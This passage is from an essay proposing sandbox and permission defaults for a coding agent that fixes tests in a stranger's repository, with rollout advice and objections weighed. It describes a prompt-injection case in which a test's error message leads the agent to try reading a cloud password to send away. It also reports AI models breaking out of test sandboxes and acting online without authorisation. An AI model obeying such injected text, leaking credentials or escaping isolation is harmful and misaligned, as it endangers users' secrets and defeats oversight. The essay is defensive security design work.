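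Training can directly target how much authority an agent uses. Tu and Tu rated actions on six kinds of authority: changing data, running new code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting more than necessary, and making lasting changes. They set limits for each task and trained a small model to stay within them. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. This was the best of three training runs, and the other two did noticeably worse on a smaller test. Tu and Tu still recommend permission checks and a sandbox.

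### A policy for a stranger's repository

Suppose a developer clones a stranger's repository and asks an agent to fix a failing test. By Tu and Tu's categories, the agent needs to change project files and run new code. It probably doesn't need secrets, and it has no reason to change anything outside the project. The policy below is a proposal based on the older cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

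| Action | Default | Historical reason | Override | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The project and installed programming tools only | TeX documents could read private files on websites that compiled them | Add one folder for this task | User |
| Editing the project | Allowed, except for version history, agent settings and files that run when the project opens | Word ran Concept's AutoOpen macro when a document opened | Approve a change to one protected file | User |
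| Running tests | Any command, in a sandbox with no network access | mpost, on TeX Live's list, could start other programs | Run one command outside the sandbox, once | User, unless an administrator forbids it |
| Installing packages | Ask, then download from an approved registry and install in the sandbox | An Office signature identified a macro's signer but did not make the macro safe | Approve one package from another source | User, unless an administrator forbids it |
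| Fetching pages | Listed documentation sites; ask about others | Forged web requests did damage even when attackers could not read the replies | Allow one site for this task | User |
| Pushing code | The agent prepares the change and the user sends it | Browsers attached a user's login to requests caused by other sites | Allow pushes to one branch until the task ends | User; an administrator for the main branch |
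| Reading credentials | Never; the sandbox contains none | Attackers persuaded people to click Enable Content | Supply a test account with few rights and an end date | Administrator, in settings outside the conversation |

The repository cannot use any of these overrides, because its author may be an attacker. A developer who works alone is also the administrator, but changes the administrator settings in a separate window, much as Office users have to leave the document to find the Unblock box.

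A program outside the sandbox should download each package without running it. The package's installation scripts then run inside the sandbox, where they have no network access.

#### A harmless action

The agent runs the tests and finds that a function miscalculates dates in leap years. It corrects the function and runs the tests again. The developer sees no prompts because the agent has only edited ordinary project files and run commands in the sandbox. If one of the stranger's tests contains hidden malicious code, it can damage the working files, but it cannot read the developer's other documents or delete the project's version history.

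#### An ambiguous action

Another test needs a missing package. The project's README has instructions for downloading it from the author's website. These may be legitimate, because small projects sometimes distribute software this way, but the agent cannot tell whether they are.

The policy therefore shows the developer a prompt with the package's name, its source and a note that the request came from the README. If the developer accepts, the package's scripts run in the sandbox, which limits the damage during the task if that was a bad choice. If the developer refuses, the agent receives a suggestion to look for a version in the approved registry.

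#### A dangerous action

A third test prints an error message with instructions for the agent to read the developer's cloud password and send it to a website "to verify the licence". The agent tries to read the password but fails because the password is not in the sandbox. The agent program reports the attempt but offers no button to allow it, because the attacker could use the same message to persuade the developer to click.

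The agent might instead try to send the project's code to the website. That site is not on the list, so the developer gets a prompt showing the address and what the agent wants to send. This prompt is the weakest point in the policy, because a developer tired of approving prompts might accept. For private code, an administrator could remove the option to accept.

### Introducing the policy

The vendor should first run the policy without enforcing it and record which actions it would have blocked. Chrome did something similar when it sent preflight requests to home devices but ignored the results. The vendor should also ask developers which tasks they could not finish, because a count of blocked actions does not distinguish a block that stops a whole task from one that delays the agent by a few seconds.

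It could then enforce the policy for a randomly chosen 5% of users who have agreed to share data. Comparing them with the rest of those users would show whether the policy itself reduced deleted files and unwanted uploads. That kind of effect can't be determined from the public figures for Office and Claude Code.

Users need a replacement workflow before the old one is blocked. TeX Live took years to offer minted users a safer program, and Microsoft improved its unblocking instructions only after withdrawing its block on macros. Agent vendors should therefore provide a reliable button for reviewing and pushing a prepared change before they stop agents from pushing code themselves.

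Temporary overrides for the old behaviour need an end date and someone responsible for reviewing them. Chromium extended one of its cookie policies seven times, so a date alone may not be enough to end an override. Six months before the deadline, the vendor could publish how many organisations still use the override and what for. If most of them need the same missing feature, the vendor should build it before the override ends.

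The vendor also needs to record whether people respond to a refusal by using the approved alternative, writing a broad allow rule, starting a session with no checks or switching to another agent. It can count most of these responses without collecting anyone's code, although people who leave for another product may disappear from the data. If more people start removing all checks, the vendor should pause the rollout and find out which restriction caused the increase.

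### Could strict defaults leave people less safe?

The strongest objection to this policy is that frustrated users may turn off all the protections. Many Claude Code users had already chosen bypass mode, and CaMeL's policies blocked so many banking tasks that some users would probably turn them off too.

A strict default can protect users less than a lenient one if enough of them turn it off. Suppose a lenient default stops 60% of dangerous actions and a strict one stops 90%. If 34 out of 100 users respond to the strict default by removing all checks, it stops only 59.4% of dangerous actions across the group (90% of 66%). It would take fewer such users if they were also the ones doing the riskiest work.

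Nobody has published how many people remove all checks because of a stricter default, and that number would settle this. The proposed policy is meant to keep the number low by allowing ordinary edits and tests without prompts. Its overrides also cover one folder, site or branch at a time, so a developer who needs one exception can keep the other protections. Randori's results suggest that narrow exceptions can recover useful work, although its plans marked the exceptions and did not depend on tired people clicking buttons.

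If many developers still choose bypass mode, the vendor could allow it only inside a container. Some would object to the extra setup, but developers could then work without prompts and without exposing the rest of their computers.

### Would a good sandbox be enough?

Another objection is that a strong sandbox makes most permissions unnecessary, as it does at Overleaf. The proposed policy already relies on a sandbox for reading the project, editing ordinary files and running tests.

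The remaining permissions mostly concern things that have to cross the sandbox boundary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where a hijacked agent can still put private data in a plausible message. Blocking email would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending the messages its user wanted. Some tasks require even broader access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

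Sandboxes also fail. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but the testers thought they had already isolated the models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment. A second check outside the sandbox, such as one that reviews pushes, can catch some of what gets through.

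The agent's work eventually leaves the sandbox. Once the test passes, the developer will probably copy the repaired project to an ordinary folder and run it with full access to their files and passwords. If a hijacked agent has hidden malicious code in the repair, the sandbox will no longer contain it. Someone has to review the agent's edits before that first run, and should review the stranger's original code too.
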